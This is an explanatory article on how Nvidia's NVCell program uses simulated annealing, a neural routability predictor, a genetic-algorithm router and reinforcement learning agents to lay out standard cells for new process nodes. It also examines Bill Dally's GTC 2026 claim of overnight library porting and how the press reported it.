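# How Nvidia uses AI to design chips: NVCell, overnight cell library porting and the limits of automation

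## What is a standard cell library, and why must it be redone for each new process?

Nvidia, the American company whose processors train and run many of the world's AI models, also uses AI to design those processors. One of its tools is NVCell, a program that lays out standard cells automatically. A standard cell is a small, reusable circuit layout, such as one for a logic gate, which computes a simple function of ones and zeros. Engineers assemble digital chips from very large numbers of these cells, and the full set for one manufacturing process is called a standard cell library. In March 2026 Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said that an AI tool now moves a library of 2,500 to 3,000 cells to a new process overnight, a job that used to take eight people about ten months.

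### From architecture to silicon

Chip design starts with the architecture. Engineers decide which blocks the chip will have, how much memory it needs and how data will move through it. They then describe the logic of each block in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which looks much like a computer program. A few lines are enough to describe a block that adds two 32-bit numbers at every tick of the chip's clock and stores the sum.

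RTL does not specify transistors. Synthesis software translates the code into a netlist, which lists components from the cell library and the connections between them. The adder becomes a few hundred logic gates and one-bit storage cells called flip-flops. Placement software gives each cell a position on the chip, and routing software then draws the wires between the cells in metal layers above the transistors. The industry calls all such software electronic design automation, or EDA.

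Alongside these steps, engineers carry out verification, checking that the design behaves as specified, mostly through simulation and mathematical proof. When they are satisfied, they send the finished design to the manufacturer, a step called tape-out. The manufacturer makes a set of masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer, and processes the silicon wafers over several months. A mistake found only in the finished chips can require new masks and another wait.

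Synthesis, placement and routing tools all depend on the library. According to *ECE 6745 Tutorial 5*, from a Cornell course on chip design, the full drawing of each cell holds too much detail, so the tools use simplified descriptions of the cell's function, speed, power use, outline size and pin locations. A team moving to a new process can therefore write RTL before the library exists, but it cannot turn the RTL into a layout.

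### Inside a two-input NAND gate

A two-input NAND ("not and") gate uses four transistors and outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one terminal, also called the gate, controls whether current can flow between two others. NMOS transistors conduct when that voltage is high (a 1), and PMOS transistors conduct when it is low (a 0). In the NAND cell, two PMOS transistors connect the power supply to the output in parallel, so either can pull the output up to 1. Two NMOS transistors connect the output to ground in series, so both must conduct to pull the output down to 0. Input A controls one transistor of each kind, and input B controls the other two.

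The lecture slides *VLSI Circuit Layout* (Kogge, 2015), from the University of Notre Dame, show how designers usually draw a cell. A metal power rail runs along the top edge and a ground rail along the bottom. A horizontal band of silicon just below the power rail holds all the PMOS transistors, and another just above the ground rail holds all the NMOS transistors. Each input has a vertical strip of conducting material that crosses both bands, forming a PMOS transistor at the upper crossing and an NMOS transistor at the lower one.

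Neighbouring transistors in a band can share the silicon between them, which saves width. From left to right, the PMOS band of the NAND gate contains power, A, output, B and power. The NMOS band contains ground, A, an internal point that needs no wire, B and output. Wires must then connect the middle of the upper band to the right end of the lower one, tie the other ends to the rails, and bring A, B and the output to pins, which are small patches of metal on a fixed grid where the routing software can attach its wires. A person can do this by eye for a NAND gate, but a flip-flop has some two dozen transistors, and their order determines both how many can share silicon and whether the wires between them will fit.

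Every cell in a library has the same height, or in some libraries a whole multiple of it, while the width depends on the circuit. A third input would add another vertical strip to the NAND cell, making it wider but no taller. The common height lets placement software set cells in long rows, where the power and ground rails connect wherever two cells touch. Engineers often measure height in tracks, the parallel lanes in which horizontal wires can run. The wiring inside a cell stays in the lowest metal layers, which leaves the upper ones free for connections between cells. Older processes often need only one layer for this internal wiring. *AutoDRI* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of an advanced process with three, in which M0 and M2 carry horizontal wires and M1 carries vertical ones.

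### What makes a cell correct, and what makes it good

Two tests check whether a layout can be manufactured and whether it is the right circuit. A design rule check (DRC) compares the drawn shapes with the manufacturer's geometric rules, such as the smallest permitted gap between two wires. A layout versus schematic test (LVS) identifies the transistors and their connections from the shapes, then compares them with the intended netlist. If the NAND gate's output wire ran slightly too close to a neighbouring wire, the cell would fail DRC but could pass LVS. A wire that wrongly connected the output to ground could pass DRC, but the cell would fail LVS.

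A layout can pass both and still be poor. Engineers judge a cell by its area, power and delay. Because the height is fixed, area depends only on width, and *NVCell* (Ren, Fojtik and Khailany, 2021), the paper that introduced Nvidia's program, names minimum width as the main goal of cell design. Power includes what the cell uses when it switches and what leaks away when it does not. Delay is the time between a change at an input and the resulting change at the output.

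A cell's delay depends heavily on the load it drives. In a Cornell course library that imitates a 45-nanometre process, a three-input NAND cell takes 16 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to switch with a light load on its output, and 183 picoseconds with a load 32 times as heavy. Wider transistors deliver more current, so they switch a heavy load faster, but they take up more area and use more power. Libraries therefore offer the same function in several drive strengths, under names like X1, X2 and X4.

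*An Open-Source Standard-Cell Library for IHP 130 nm Developed by Students* (Castañeda, Recchioni and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly modest library of 220 cells from ETH Zurich, for an old process. It covers every possible transistor arrangement for single-stage gates with up to four inputs, and adds multi-stage gates, flip-flops, latches and various helper cells. Most come in strengths X1 and X2, but inverters, which reverse a signal, and buffers, which only strengthen it, go up to X64. Commercial libraries have more functions and more strengths, and often include extra versions of a cell with transistors that trade speed against leakage. Ren and colleagues put the usual number at thousands of cells per process.

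The Zurich group also measured the effect of a larger library. They laid out a block that multiplies an 8×8 matrix by a vector, first with a starter library of 39 cells and later with the full 220. Cell area fell from 1.36 to 0.92 square millimetres, and the shortest workable clock period fell from 6.05 to 5.05 nanoseconds, though some of the gain came from the lecturers' later tuning of the cells rather than the greater variety. Compared with the library that comes with the process, the students' version took 35% less area and 39% less energy, but its clock period was 3% longer. Castañeda and colleagues attribute the savings to smaller transistors.

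In the course they describe, nineteen students made 164 cells. For each cell, a student drew the schematic and layout, simulated its timing and power, generated five kinds of file for the design tools, and built a small digital circuit to confirm that the cell worked with the others. The instructors first checked most of the work by hand, but this took too long, so they replaced most of the manual checking with scripts and extra design rule checks. The cells were for a 130-nanometre process, which has fewer and more lenient design rules than today's processes.

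### What changes at a new process node

A process node is one generation of manufacturing process, with its own dimensions and rules. Its name is a label and no longer measures anything on the chip. In a "2-nanometre" process, neighbouring gate strips are nearly 50 nanometres apart. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* reports the dimensions that imec, a Belgian research organisation that works with most large chipmakers, expects for the coming nodes:

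| Node | Distance between gate strips | Cell height | Tracks per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 (2 nm class) | 48 nm | 132 nm | 6 |
| A14 (1.4 nm class) | 45 nm | 115 nm | 5.5 |
| A10 (1 nm class) | 42 nm | 98 nm | 5.5 |
| A7 (0.7 nm class) | 42 nm | 80 nm | 4.5 |

Actual products differ somewhat from the figures in the table, but the figures show why an old layout can't simply be scaled down. Between N2 and A10, the spacing of the gate strips shrinks to 87.5% of its old value and the cell height to about 74%. An N2 cell scaled to 87.5% in both directions would be 115.5 nanometres tall, too tall for a 98-nanometre row. If it were scaled to 74% instead, its gate strips would be less than 36 nanometres apart, closer than the 42-nanometre minimum for the process.

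The old drawing also can't be reused by stretching it by a different factor in each direction, because the number of tracks changes too. imec's *The near-term logic technology roadmap* defines cell height as the number of tracks times the distance between them, so a cell can be made shorter by moving the wires closer together or by using fewer tracks. *Scaling Standard Cell Layout Using Track Height Compression and Design Technology Co-Optimization*, by Cheng, Kang and colleagues, cites an industry roadmap in which the distance between gate strips levels off at around 40 nanometres and the distance between the lowest wires at around 16. Further savings then have to come largely from removing tracks. A wire that ran in a removed track needs a new path, and in a crowded cell this may force the transistors into a different order.

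Sometimes the transistors themselves change shape. At the 2-nanometre node, manufacturers are replacing fin-shaped transistors with ones made of stacked thin sheets, each surrounded by the gate. From A7 on, imec expects to stack the NMOS and PMOS transistors on top of each other instead of in side-by-side bands like those in the NAND cell above. A new process may also change how power reaches the transistors. Silicon Semiconductor's *NanoIC extends its PDK portfolio* describes an experimental imec design kit for A14 that brings power in through the back of the wafer and has its own 162-cell library.

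Each cell's layout must also obey the process's design rules. Chen and colleagues work with eleven that are typical of processes below 7 nanometres, and each is simple to state. For example, wire ends that face each other on the same track must be a minimum distance apart, every piece of wire must have a minimum length, and wires that run alongside each other on adjacent tracks must do so for at least a set distance. The rules are harder to satisfy together. Ren and colleagues observe that most of the added complexity comes from rules that tie together several shapes that used to be independent, so lengthening a wire to satisfy one rule can easily break another.

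Chen and colleagues showed how much the rules alone can change a cell by having software lay out the same small logic gate under two rule sets. The first assumed that the manufacturer prints each piece of wire on the lowest metal layer directly, and the software produced short, separate segments. The second assumed that the manufacturer prints continuous lines and then cuts them using extra "cut" masks, where cuts from the same mask must stay 37 nanometres apart. Under those rules, the software produced long lines with breaks only at permitted places. Both layouts implement the same circuit, and both pass DRC and LVS under their own rules.

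Mistakes in a cell are serious because a chip repeats each cell so many times. Chen and colleagues built three circuits from cells whose layout software had ignored some of the rules. The smallest circuit, with 246 cells, had 928 violations inside its cells, and the largest, with 52,557 cells, had 168,410. When the cells followed all the rules, none of the circuits had any such violations.

A new node does not always mean starting again. TSMC (2026), the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, has announced A13, a direct shrink of its A14 process with compatible design rules. Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, said customers would benefit "with minimal redesign" (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*). But the shrink saves only 6% of the area, or about 3% in each direction. For the full step from N2 to A14, TSMC promises over 20% more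 logic in the same area, and a step of that size generally requires new layouts. The timing and power figures also need new simulations because the new transistors behave differently.

### Learning from a score

Checking a layout is much easier than producing one, and for problems like this researchers often use reinforcement learning, which trains a program through the results of its own actions. At each step the program observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. It chooses actions according to a policy, now usually a neural network that assigns each possible action a probability based on the state. Training makes actions that lead to more reward in the long run more likely. When Ren and colleagues applied this to faulty wiring, the state consisted of the existing wires and the positions of the rule violations, and an action added a bit of wire at one point of the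 grid. Each step carried a small penalty, and removing violations brought a large reward. The method appealed to them mainly because a separate DRC program could supply the score, so nobody had to rewrite the design rules as equations for the learning program.

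## What did Bill Dally say at GTC 2026?

Bill Dally spoke on stage with Jeff Dean of Google on 18 March 2026 at GTC, Nvidia's annual conference in San Jose, California. He described NVCell as "a program based on reinforcement learning" and said that it now ports Nvidia's standard cell library overnight on one GPU (graphics processing unit). He also said that the resulting cells are as good as or better than human designs in size, power and delay. His remarks did not get wide press coverage until April.

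### The speakers and the session

Dally became Nvidia's chief scientist in January 2009, according to his Nvidia staff biography, after 12 years at Stanford, where he chaired the computer science department. Before that, he led the building of experimental parallel computers at MIT. He also runs Nvidia's research division of roughly 300 researchers. His publications include *Accelerating Chip Design with Machine Learning* (2020), written with colleagues including Brucek Khailany and Mark Haoxing Ren, who also co-wrote the NVCell paper. Dally is therefore well placed to know the figures, though he was describing his own division's work.

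Dean is chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, and a leader of Google's Gemini models. Google designs its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and has used reinforcement learning to arrange their components.

Nvidia's *GTC 2026 Recommended Sessions* lists the conversation as "Advancing to AI's Next Frontier: Insights From Jeff Dean and Bill Dally", starting at 4 p.m. Pacific time. One attendee's online schedule, *Physical AI, Robotics, and Vision Language Models (VLMs)*, lists it as an hour long, at the San Jose Civic.

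Much of that hour had little to do with designing chips. Computer Weekly (2026) published a fairly full account of the conversation. Dean argued that software made for people is too slow for AI agents, which carry out long tasks using tools. A programmer hardly notices how long a compiler takes to start, but an agent works so fast that the same delay holds it up. Dally asked how close the industry was to a model that could run experiments, choose its data and train its own successor. Dean answered "not quite there yet", but said a researcher can already describe a line of research in ordinary language and have an AI system run the experiments.

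Dally said he wants fairly large models to produce 10,000 to 20,000 tokens (word fragments) per second. At that speed, most of the delay comes from moving data between chips, so Nvidia is experimenting with simpler routers that carry 200 gigabits per second instead of 400 but pass data on in under 50 nanoseconds. Moving data also uses most of the energy. By Dally's figures, one multiplication and addition in Nvidia's four-bit number format takes 10 femtojoules, and fetching the numbers from external memory takes about 1,000 times as much. Nvidia is therefore looking at ways to stack memory directly on top of the processor.

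The discussion of AI in chip design starts about 24 minutes into the video, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI. Dean brought up AlphaChip, Google's work on using AI for chip layout, and Dally described Nvidia's tools.

### The porting claim

PC Gamer's *Not that we should be at all surprised, but Nvidia leans on AI* has the longest published transcription of Dally's remarks about NVCell. Dally said the library has "about 2,500 - 3,000 cells" and that porting it used to take eight people about ten months, or 80 person-months. With NVCell, he said, "it's overnight on one GPU".

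The old figure means each person finished an average of 31 to 38 cells per month, or between one and two per working day. The cells vary widely in complexity, from two-transistor inverters to flip-flops.

Dally first said that the results were "actually better than the human designs" in cell size, power dissipation and delay. He then said, "It matches or exceeds the human." The second claim is weaker, and so safer to repeat, because it allows for cells that are only as good as the ones people drew. He didn't say in this passage how much better the cells are, or how many of them are better. A little later, he gave a margin of 20 or 30% for Nvidia's AI-designed arithmetic circuits.

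The National University of Singapore published a later talk by Dally in June 2026, and a transcript and summary are available under the title *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). According to the summary, designing a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years. The 80 person-months that NVCell saves are a little under seven person-years, or about 0.2% of that. The ten months may well have mattered more than the wages, because chip layout has to wait for the library. How much of that wait NVCell removes depends on what the overnight run includes.

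A chart in Dally's Singapore talk also gives an idea of how often the job comes up. It covers 12 years of Nvidia's GPUs, from the Kepler generation of 2012 to Blackwell, and the chips on it used five processes: 28, 16, 7, 5 and 4 nanometres. This line of chips therefore moved to a new process at most four times in that period. The total for the company could be higher, because Samsung makes some of Nvidia's chips and TSMC makes others, and each manufacturer's processes have their own design rules.

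### How the remark spread

Dean posted the video on X on 27 March, nine days after the event. Blockchain.News' *Jeff Dean and Bill Dally GTC 2026* (2026), an account of his post, lists the topics as computer architecture, model training, specialised hardware for running models, and the connections between chips, but does not mention using AI to design chips. That part of the video seems to have reached its audience through short extracts. PC Gamer's writer credited an X account called Bearly AI with drawing attention to the NVCell remark.

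The story reached many more readers through articles such as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*. SlashGear's *Nvidia Claims AI Made This 10-Month Job Accomplishable In One Night* (2026) is a later retelling. The articles agree on the eight people and the ten months but differ on other details:

| Article | Name of the tool | Cells in the library | Time with the tool | Quality compared with human designs |
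|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC Gamer | NVCell | 2,500 to 3,000 | Overnight on one GPU | "Better", then "matches or exceeds" |
| Computer Weekly | NVCell | Up to 3,000 | Not given | Better |
| Tom's Hardware | NB-Cell | Roughly 2,500 to 3,000 | Overnight on one GPU | Not given for the cells |
| *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* | NVCell | Around 2,500 to 3,000 | Overnight on one GPU | Match or exceed |
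| SlashGear | NVCell | Around 2,500 to 3,000 | One night on one GPU | Better |

All five articles draw on the same few sentences from Dally, so their agreement is good evidence of what he said but not further evidence that it is true. The quotations are also not exact. PC Gamer and Tom's Hardware give slightly different versions of his remark about verification. Computer Weekly quotes him on NVCell but leaves out the words about the overnight run without marking the gap, so someone who read only that article would read that the program beats human designers on quality, but not that it is faster.

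Some of the press coverage went further than Dally did. Tom's Hardware called the work a "GPU design task" in its headline, which is only loosely true, because porting a cell library involves no decisions about what the GPU will do. SlashGear wrote of "replacing eight engineers with one GPU" and said there "seems to be no catch", although it also said it was unclear how long NVCell had taken to develop. Dally compared two ways of doing a job, and none of the articles quotes him on what happened to the eight people. According to the summary of his Singapore talk, he expects AI agents to take over entry-level coding jobs but sees growing opportunities in hardware design, and he encouraged students to go into it.

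PC Gamer introduced NVCell as an "AI agent", which could also mislead. Part of NVCell is an agent in the reinforcement learning sense, meaning a program that learns by acting. But in 2026 most readers will think of a language model that plans and carries out long tasks. Nvidia uses such agents in chip design, though NVCell isn't one of them.

### NB-Cell or NVCell?

The correct name is NVCell, which Nvidia's researchers used in the title of their 2021 paper, and Nvidia has no separate tool called "NB-Cell". The "NV" follows the pattern of other Nvidia names, such as NVLink and NVFP4. "NB-Cell" is probably a mishearing, since "V" and "B" sound alike. The same Tom's Hardware article also writes the names of Nvidia's language models ChipNeMo and BugNeMo as "Chip Nemo" and "Bug Nemo", which suggests that the writer was working from the sound of the talk.

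Dally did not give an exact version of NVCell, saying only, "I think we're up to NVCell 2 or 3 now." The program that runs overnight is therefore a successor to the one in the 2021 paper, so that paper's results do not show how well the current version performs.

### The other uses Dally named

Dally also described PrefixRL, a reinforcement learning program that designs arithmetic circuits such as adders, and ChipNeMo and BugNeMo, language models that Nvidia trained further on its internal design documents. Nvidia also uses agents to explore possible architectures and is looking for ways to speed up verification with AI. But Dally said that fully automatic design of a new GPU is still a long way off.

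## How does NVCell lay out a cell?

NVCell first arranges a cell's transistors and then wires them together. The version that Ren and colleagues published in 2021 mostly uses conventional search methods. It also uses two reinforcement learning (RL) agents, one to repair wiring that breaks the design rules and another as a faster alternative for arranging the transistors.

Ren and colleagues presented this version in an invited paper at the Design Automation Conference in December 2021. Nvidia has revised the program since, but the basic design may well be the same. In 2026, *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* still described NVCell as a genetic algorithm paired with an RL agent, though the article may draw on the older papers.

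The 2021 version of NVCell starts from a list of the circuit's transistors, the connections between them and the rules of the new process. It doesn't adapt an old layout, although the word "porting" suggests that it does. An engineer's earlier layout serves only as a comparison for the result.

The program has seven main parts, and only two of them use RL:

| Part | Job | Kind of method |
|---|---|---|
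| Annealing placer | Arranges the transistors and pins | Conventional search |
| Routability predictor | Predicts whether the wires will fit | Neural network trained on labelled examples |
| RL placer | Arranges the transistors and pins faster | Reinforcement learning |
| Maze router | Finds a path for each wire | Conventional search |
| Genetic algorithm | Combines wirings to find better ones | Conventional search |
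| Rule fixer | Adds wire to remove rule violations | Reinforcement learning |
| Sticks | Checks the layout and converts it to a full drawing | Conventional software |

### Arranging the transistors

NVCell stores a placement as three lists: the PMOS transistors in the upper band, the NMOS transistors in the lower band, and the pins. Dally (2023), in *GPUs, Deep Learning, and Chip Design*, gives a small example with five columns:

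| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMOS transistor | 3 | 4 | none | 1 | 2 |
| NMOS transistor | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Pin | A | none | B | C | none |

The columns matter because one vertical strip can control both transistors in a column if they have the same input, as in the NAND cell. Earlier placement programs often chose the pairs first and then ordered them. But a pairing that looks good can rule out a good order, so NVCell searches for the pairs and their order together. In Dally's example, swapping PMOS transistors 4 and 1 changes two of the pairs and the order of the upper band at once.

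The search uses three kinds of change. A "swap" exchanges transistors, a "move" shifts them to another place in the row, and a "flip" reverses their left and right terminals. Each can apply to a run of neighbouring transistors in one band, a run of whole pairs, or the pins.

The NAND cell shows why flips are useful. Its two PMOS transistors each connect power to the output. If both have power on the left and the output on the right, the output side of the first faces the power side of the second. Those sides can't share silicon, so the cell needs a gap between them. Flipping the second transistor brings the two output sides together and closes the gap.

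To compare placements, NVCell gives each one a cost:

cost = a × width + b × routability estimate + c × rule violations

The weights a, b and c determine how much each problem counts, and a lower cost is better. The cell has no wires yet, so the violations here concern how the transistors are arranged. Because the cost includes routability as well as width, a slightly wider placement can have a lower cost than a narrower one that leaves too little room for wires.

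A simple program would keep every change that improves the placement and undo the rest. It would soon get stuck at a placement that no single change improves, even though a much better one exists several changes away. Simulated annealing avoids getting stuck by sometimes accepting a change for the worse. Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi took the idea from physics in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing* (1983). When a molten material cools slowly, its atoms can settle into an orderly crystal.

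In their method, the program always accepts a change that lowers the cost. It accepts one that raises the cost by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a number called the temperature. A change that adds 1 to the cost has a 37% chance of being accepted at a temperature of 1, and less than a 2% chance at 0.25. The search starts at a high temperature, when it can rearrange almost anything, and the temperature falls until the search makes only small improvements.

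Kirkpatrick and colleagues worked at IBM and tested the method on chip design from the start. In one test, they divided the roughly 5,000 logic gates of a processor between two chips, trying to minimise the connections between the chips. Annealing produced chips with 353 and 321 pins, while accepting only improvements produced chips with about 700.

If the temperature falls too quickly, the search settles on a poor arrangement, and if it falls too slowly, the program wastes time on random changes. NVCell uses the modified Lam schedule, which Cicirello (2020) describes in full in *Optimizing the Modified Lam Annealing Schedule*. The schedule sets a target for how often the search should accept a change. The target starts at 100%, drops to 44% over the first 15% of the run, stays there for the next 50%, and falls towards zero over the remaining 35%.

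The program keeps a running estimate of its acceptance rate. After each step, it lowers the temperature by 0.1% if the rate is above the target and otherwise raises it by about the same amount. Nobody has to choose a starting temperature or cooling rate for each cell, which is convenient for a library that contains both two-transistor inverters and large flip-flops.

### Predicting whether the wires will fit

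Wiring a placement is the surest way to test it, but this takes too long to do after every change, so NVCell's annealing placer uses a rough estimate. For each net (a group of terminals that the wiring must join), it draws a horizontal line from the leftmost terminal to the rightmost. It then counts the lines that pass over each position and combines the highest count and the average into one score. In an example from Ho, Ho and colleagues' *NVCell 2*, the highest count is four, so four horizontal wires need space at that point.

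The estimate resembles one that Kirkpatrick and colleagues used in 1983 to arrange 98 chips on a module for an IBM computer. They counted the nets that crossed each boundary between rows or columns of chips, and annealing reduced the highest counts by about 30%.

NVCell's estimate usually worked well, but some placements with good scores failed. Although they had enough tracks for the wires, some transistor terminals had no access to M1, the lowest metal layer that NVCell uses for routing. Counting lines does not reveal this problem, so Ren and colleagues trained a neural network to predict it.

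The network receives eight numbers for each column of the cell, describing features such as how many pins are nearby, how many nets cross the column, and whether the transistors connect to their neighbours. It applies the same small filters all along the cell and keeps the strongest response to each, so it can handle cells of any width. It then classifies the placement as routable, routable with rule violations, or not routable.

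Ren and colleagues used NVCell itself to produce the training examples. They generated 20 placements for each of 90% of the cells and labelled every placement by running the router on it. They gave the router less computing time than usual, which sped up the labelling and made the network's predictions more pessimistic. On the remaining cells, the network classified over 92% of placements correctly.

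The network is slower than counting lines, so NVCell uses it only in the last steps of annealing. It still led to successful layouts for an additional 9.5% of cells. Much of NVCell's success therefore came from choosing placements that were easier to wire. The network is trained on labelled examples and takes no actions, so this part of the program is not RL.

### A faster placer

Annealing can take more than an hour on a complicated cell, so Ren and colleagues also trained an RL agent that places the transistors in seconds. The agent starts with an empty cell and fills it from left to right. At each step, it chooses a PMOS and an NMOS transistor for the next column and decides which pin to place. It can leave any of these spots empty by choosing a dummy.

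The agent's input is a graph of the circuit in which every transistor and pin is a node. An edge links two nodes if a wire must connect their terminals, and its label gives the terminal types. Each node includes information such as the transistor's size and whether the agent has already placed it.

A neural network represents each node as a list of numbers. It updates a node's list by transforming it and adding the lists of the neighbouring nodes, each adjusted for the type of connection. After these updates, a transistor's list describes both the transistor and the circuit around it.

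The network then multiplies the list for each unplaced transistor, number by number, with the lists for the pair it has just placed. It uses the products to calculate how likely the agent is to choose each transistor next. Ren and colleagues chose this step because the next pair should be closely related to the last one. Transistors that have a connection in common can often share silicon.

The agent's reward is the negative of the cost used in simulated annealing, so both placers optimize the same objective. Training began with placements that annealing had already produced for 90% of the cells. On the other 10%, the agent matched annealing's width for 84% of cells, and its cells were 1.3% wider on average. When Ren and colleagues trained it further on each test cell, it matched annealing on 91%, and the average excess width fell to 0.6%. By August 2023, Dally was giving a figure of 97%.

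In these results, the RL placer is much faster than annealing but slightly worse. The first result, 84%, probably reflects annealing's examples more than trial and error. The later training on individual cells, which is closer to what most people mean by reinforcement learning, added seven percentage points.

### Finding paths for the wires

Once the transistors are placed, a maze router connects their terminals. It starts at one terminal and marks every free neighbouring point on the grid with a 1, then every free neighbour of those points with a 2, and so on until it reaches the other terminal. It finds a shortest path by following the numbers back down, then treats that path as blocked and connects the next pair.

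Because this method draws one wire at a time, an early wire can fill the only gap that a later one needs, so the result depends heavily on the order. NVCell draws the wires in many random orders instead of trying to work out the best one in advance, then improves the resulting wirings with a genetic algorithm.

Genetic algorithms imitate natural selection. They keep a population of candidate solutions, combine parts of two candidates into a new one (crossover), and make small random changes (mutation). They score each candidate's fitness and keep the best. In NVCell, a candidate is a complete or partial wiring of the cell, and its fitness depends on how many terminal pairs remain unconnected and how many design rules it breaks.

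Crossover exchanges whole segments of wire, so a new candidate can combine good wiring around the inputs from one parent with good wiring around the output from another. Ren and colleagues chose segments as the unit to preserve such "routing islands" from one generation to the next.

The complete routing loop works as follows:

1. NVCell lists all the pairs of terminals that need a connection.
2. The maze router produces a first population of K wirings, using a random order of connections for each.
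3. The genetic algorithm picks two wirings from the population and combines them.
4. It makes random changes to the combined wiring.
5. The maze router tries to connect any pairs that are still unconnected, again in random order.
6. The RL agent adds wire to remove rule violations, and a checker counts those that remain.
7. If there are none, NVCell returns the wiring and stops.
8. Otherwise, it repeats steps 3 to 7 until it has K new wirings. It then keeps the best K from the old and new wirings together, and starts the next generation.

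The loop stops as soon as it finds a clean wiring, or after a set number of generations if it finds none. A longer search at this stage would not make the cell any smaller, because its width depends on the placement. It might, however, find shorter wires, which tend to make a cell faster and reduce its power use. Ren and colleagues mention that the fitness score could also include total wire length.

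*Embracing Machine Learning in EDA* (Ren, 2022) uses this loop as an example of machine learning and conventional algorithms working closely together. According to Ren, conventional algorithms are robust and need little training data but oversimplify complex problems, whereas machine learning can handle the complexity but depends heavily on data. NVCell therefore leaves ordinary pathfinding to the maze router, which needs no training, and uses RL for the design rules.

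### Repairing the wiring

Dally has described the repair step as "a video game for fixing design rule errors in a standard cell", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU-powered AI is creating chips with 'better than human design'*. The step works on the grid of points on M1, the layer with the most difficult rules. On the other layers, the maze router can avoid violations while it looks for paths.

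The agent observes the existing wires, the positions of the violations and a mask that limits where it can draw. It then chooses the next grid point to fill with metal. Each step carries a small penalty and removing violations brings a large reward, so the agent does best by removing them with as little new wire as possible.

Adding wire can repair a layout because some rules require more metal than the maze router has drawn. For example, if a rule requires each piece of wire to cover at least three grid points and one piece covers only two, extending it by a point removes the violation. The extension may bring the end of the wire too close to another wire on the same track, so the agent has to choose the right direction.

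The agent can't remove or move wires, so it can't fix badly wrong wiring. If two wires block each other's best paths, the genetic algorithm and the maze router have to find another arrangement. That arrangement doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the agent can fix it by adding a little metal.

Ren and colleagues trained the agent with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used RL method that improves the policy in small steps. They trained it on only one cell, using one Nvidia V100 GPU.

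### Why one flip-flop was enough

In the 2020 version of their work, Ren and colleagues reported training the agent on one flip-flop, 19 gate strips wide. The trained agent then worked on all the other library cells they tried, including a specialised flip-flop 35 strips wide.

The agent could do this because design rule violations are local. A rule about the distance between two wire ends depends only on the metal near those ends, not on whether the cell is a flip-flop or an adder, or where in the cell the ends are. The agent's neural network suits this kind of problem because it applies the same 3×3 filters at every point of the grid, so a filter that responds to a pattern of wires in one place responds to it everywhere.

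The network also has to accept cells that vary in width and number of nets. Its filters slide over the grid and can cover any width. The number of nets doesn't change the form of the input, because all the nets share one grid of wires.

Training on one cell still gave the agent many different wirings and violations to practise on. Several copies of the game ran in parallel, and the maze router connected the flip-flop in a new random order at the start of each round. Ren and colleagues found that retraining the agent on individual cells improved the results further.

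Finding complete wire paths would have been much harder to learn from one example. A long wire may have to avoid obstacles anywhere in the cell, so a good path depends on the whole layout. Earlier researchers had trained RL agents to choose a wire's direction at each step, but Ren and colleagues saw little reason to teach an agent what maze routers already do efficiently.

### Why the rules need no formula

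Some other layout programs give the whole routing problem to a mathematical solver. Engineers must first translate every design rule into logical statements or linear inequalities. For the rule that each wire must cover at least three grid points, an engineer could write that if a wire begins at point 5 of a track, points 6 and 7 must also contain metal. The solver needs a similar statement for every point on every track, and other rules involve several wires at once.

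Ren and colleagues doubted that every rule of an advanced process would fit these forms efficiently. Even if they all did, the number of statements would grow quickly with cell size, and engineers would have to rewrite them by hand for each new process.

The RL agent needs only a checker, which is easier to write because it has to detect violations but not describe every acceptable layout. The agent learns through practice which additions remove violations. If the rules change, engineers can replace the checker and retrain the agent.

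The method still requires people to write the checker and to program the maze router with the rules for the layers that the agent doesn't handle. NVCell may also fail to find a legal wiring when one exists, whereas a solver can sometimes prove that a placement has none.

Ren and colleagues expected the approach to work on future processes with new rules. Whether it would is the key question for porting, but their results come from one library on one process. The agent's success on new cells does not show how much retraining or other work a new process would need.

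### What the first versions achieved

Ren and colleagues tested both versions on more than 1,000 cells from an industrial library and compared the results with the library's own layouts. They counted a layout as clean if it passed both DRC and LVS.

| | 2020 version | 2021 version |
|---|---|---|
| Cells with clean layouts | Over 75% | Over 92% |
| Clean layouts narrower than the library's | 22% | 15% |
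| Clean layouts wider than the library's | None | Under 2% |

The rest of the clean layouts were the same width as the library's cells. The 2021 version matched or beat the library's width on just over 90% of the cells it attempted. The narrower layouts saved one to eight gate strips and included some important flip-flops and arithmetic cells.

The new routability predictor accounts for 9.5 percentage points of the improvement if the figure refers to the whole library. Ren and colleagues do not explain the rest. The share of narrower layouts fell partly because the total grew, since the cells that only the 2021 version could wire were presumably harder to shrink. But 22% of 75% is 16.5%, while 15% of 92% is 13.8%, so the newer version also seems to have produced narrower layouts than the library's for somewhat fewer cells overall.

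The comparison may overstate NVCell's advantage over human designers, because the engineers had not tried to give every cell in the library the minimum width. *Standard Cell Routing with Reinforcement Learning and Genetic Algorithm*, a 2021 paper on the router by Ren and Fojtik, gives a better example of superhuman performance. The program wired a cell that engineers had considered impossible to wire by hand, which made the cell 11% smaller.

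All these results concern size. Ren and colleagues did not report the power use or delay of NVCell's layouts, so their work does not support Dally's later claim that the program also matches or exceeds people on those measures. They also did not report how many cells the genetic algorithm could wire without the RL agent, so it is hard to say how much of the success was due to reinforcement learning.

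Most cells took between a few seconds and a few minutes, and the largest took a couple of hours. The program ran on a server with Intel CPUs, using up to 20 threads. Its main part was written in Python and Sticks in Perl. Both languages are slow for this kind of work, and Ren and colleagues expected a large improvement from rewriting the programs in C++.

NVCell still failed on up to 8% of the cells it attempted, though it could produce clean layouts for some of these if they were allowed to be wider. Ren and colleagues left out cells two or more rows tall because Sticks could not handle them. By 2023, Ho and colleagues had raised the share of clean layouts to 98.9% with NVCell 2, mainly by better predicting and avoiding wiring problems.

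## How did later versions handle the cells that NVCell could not wire?

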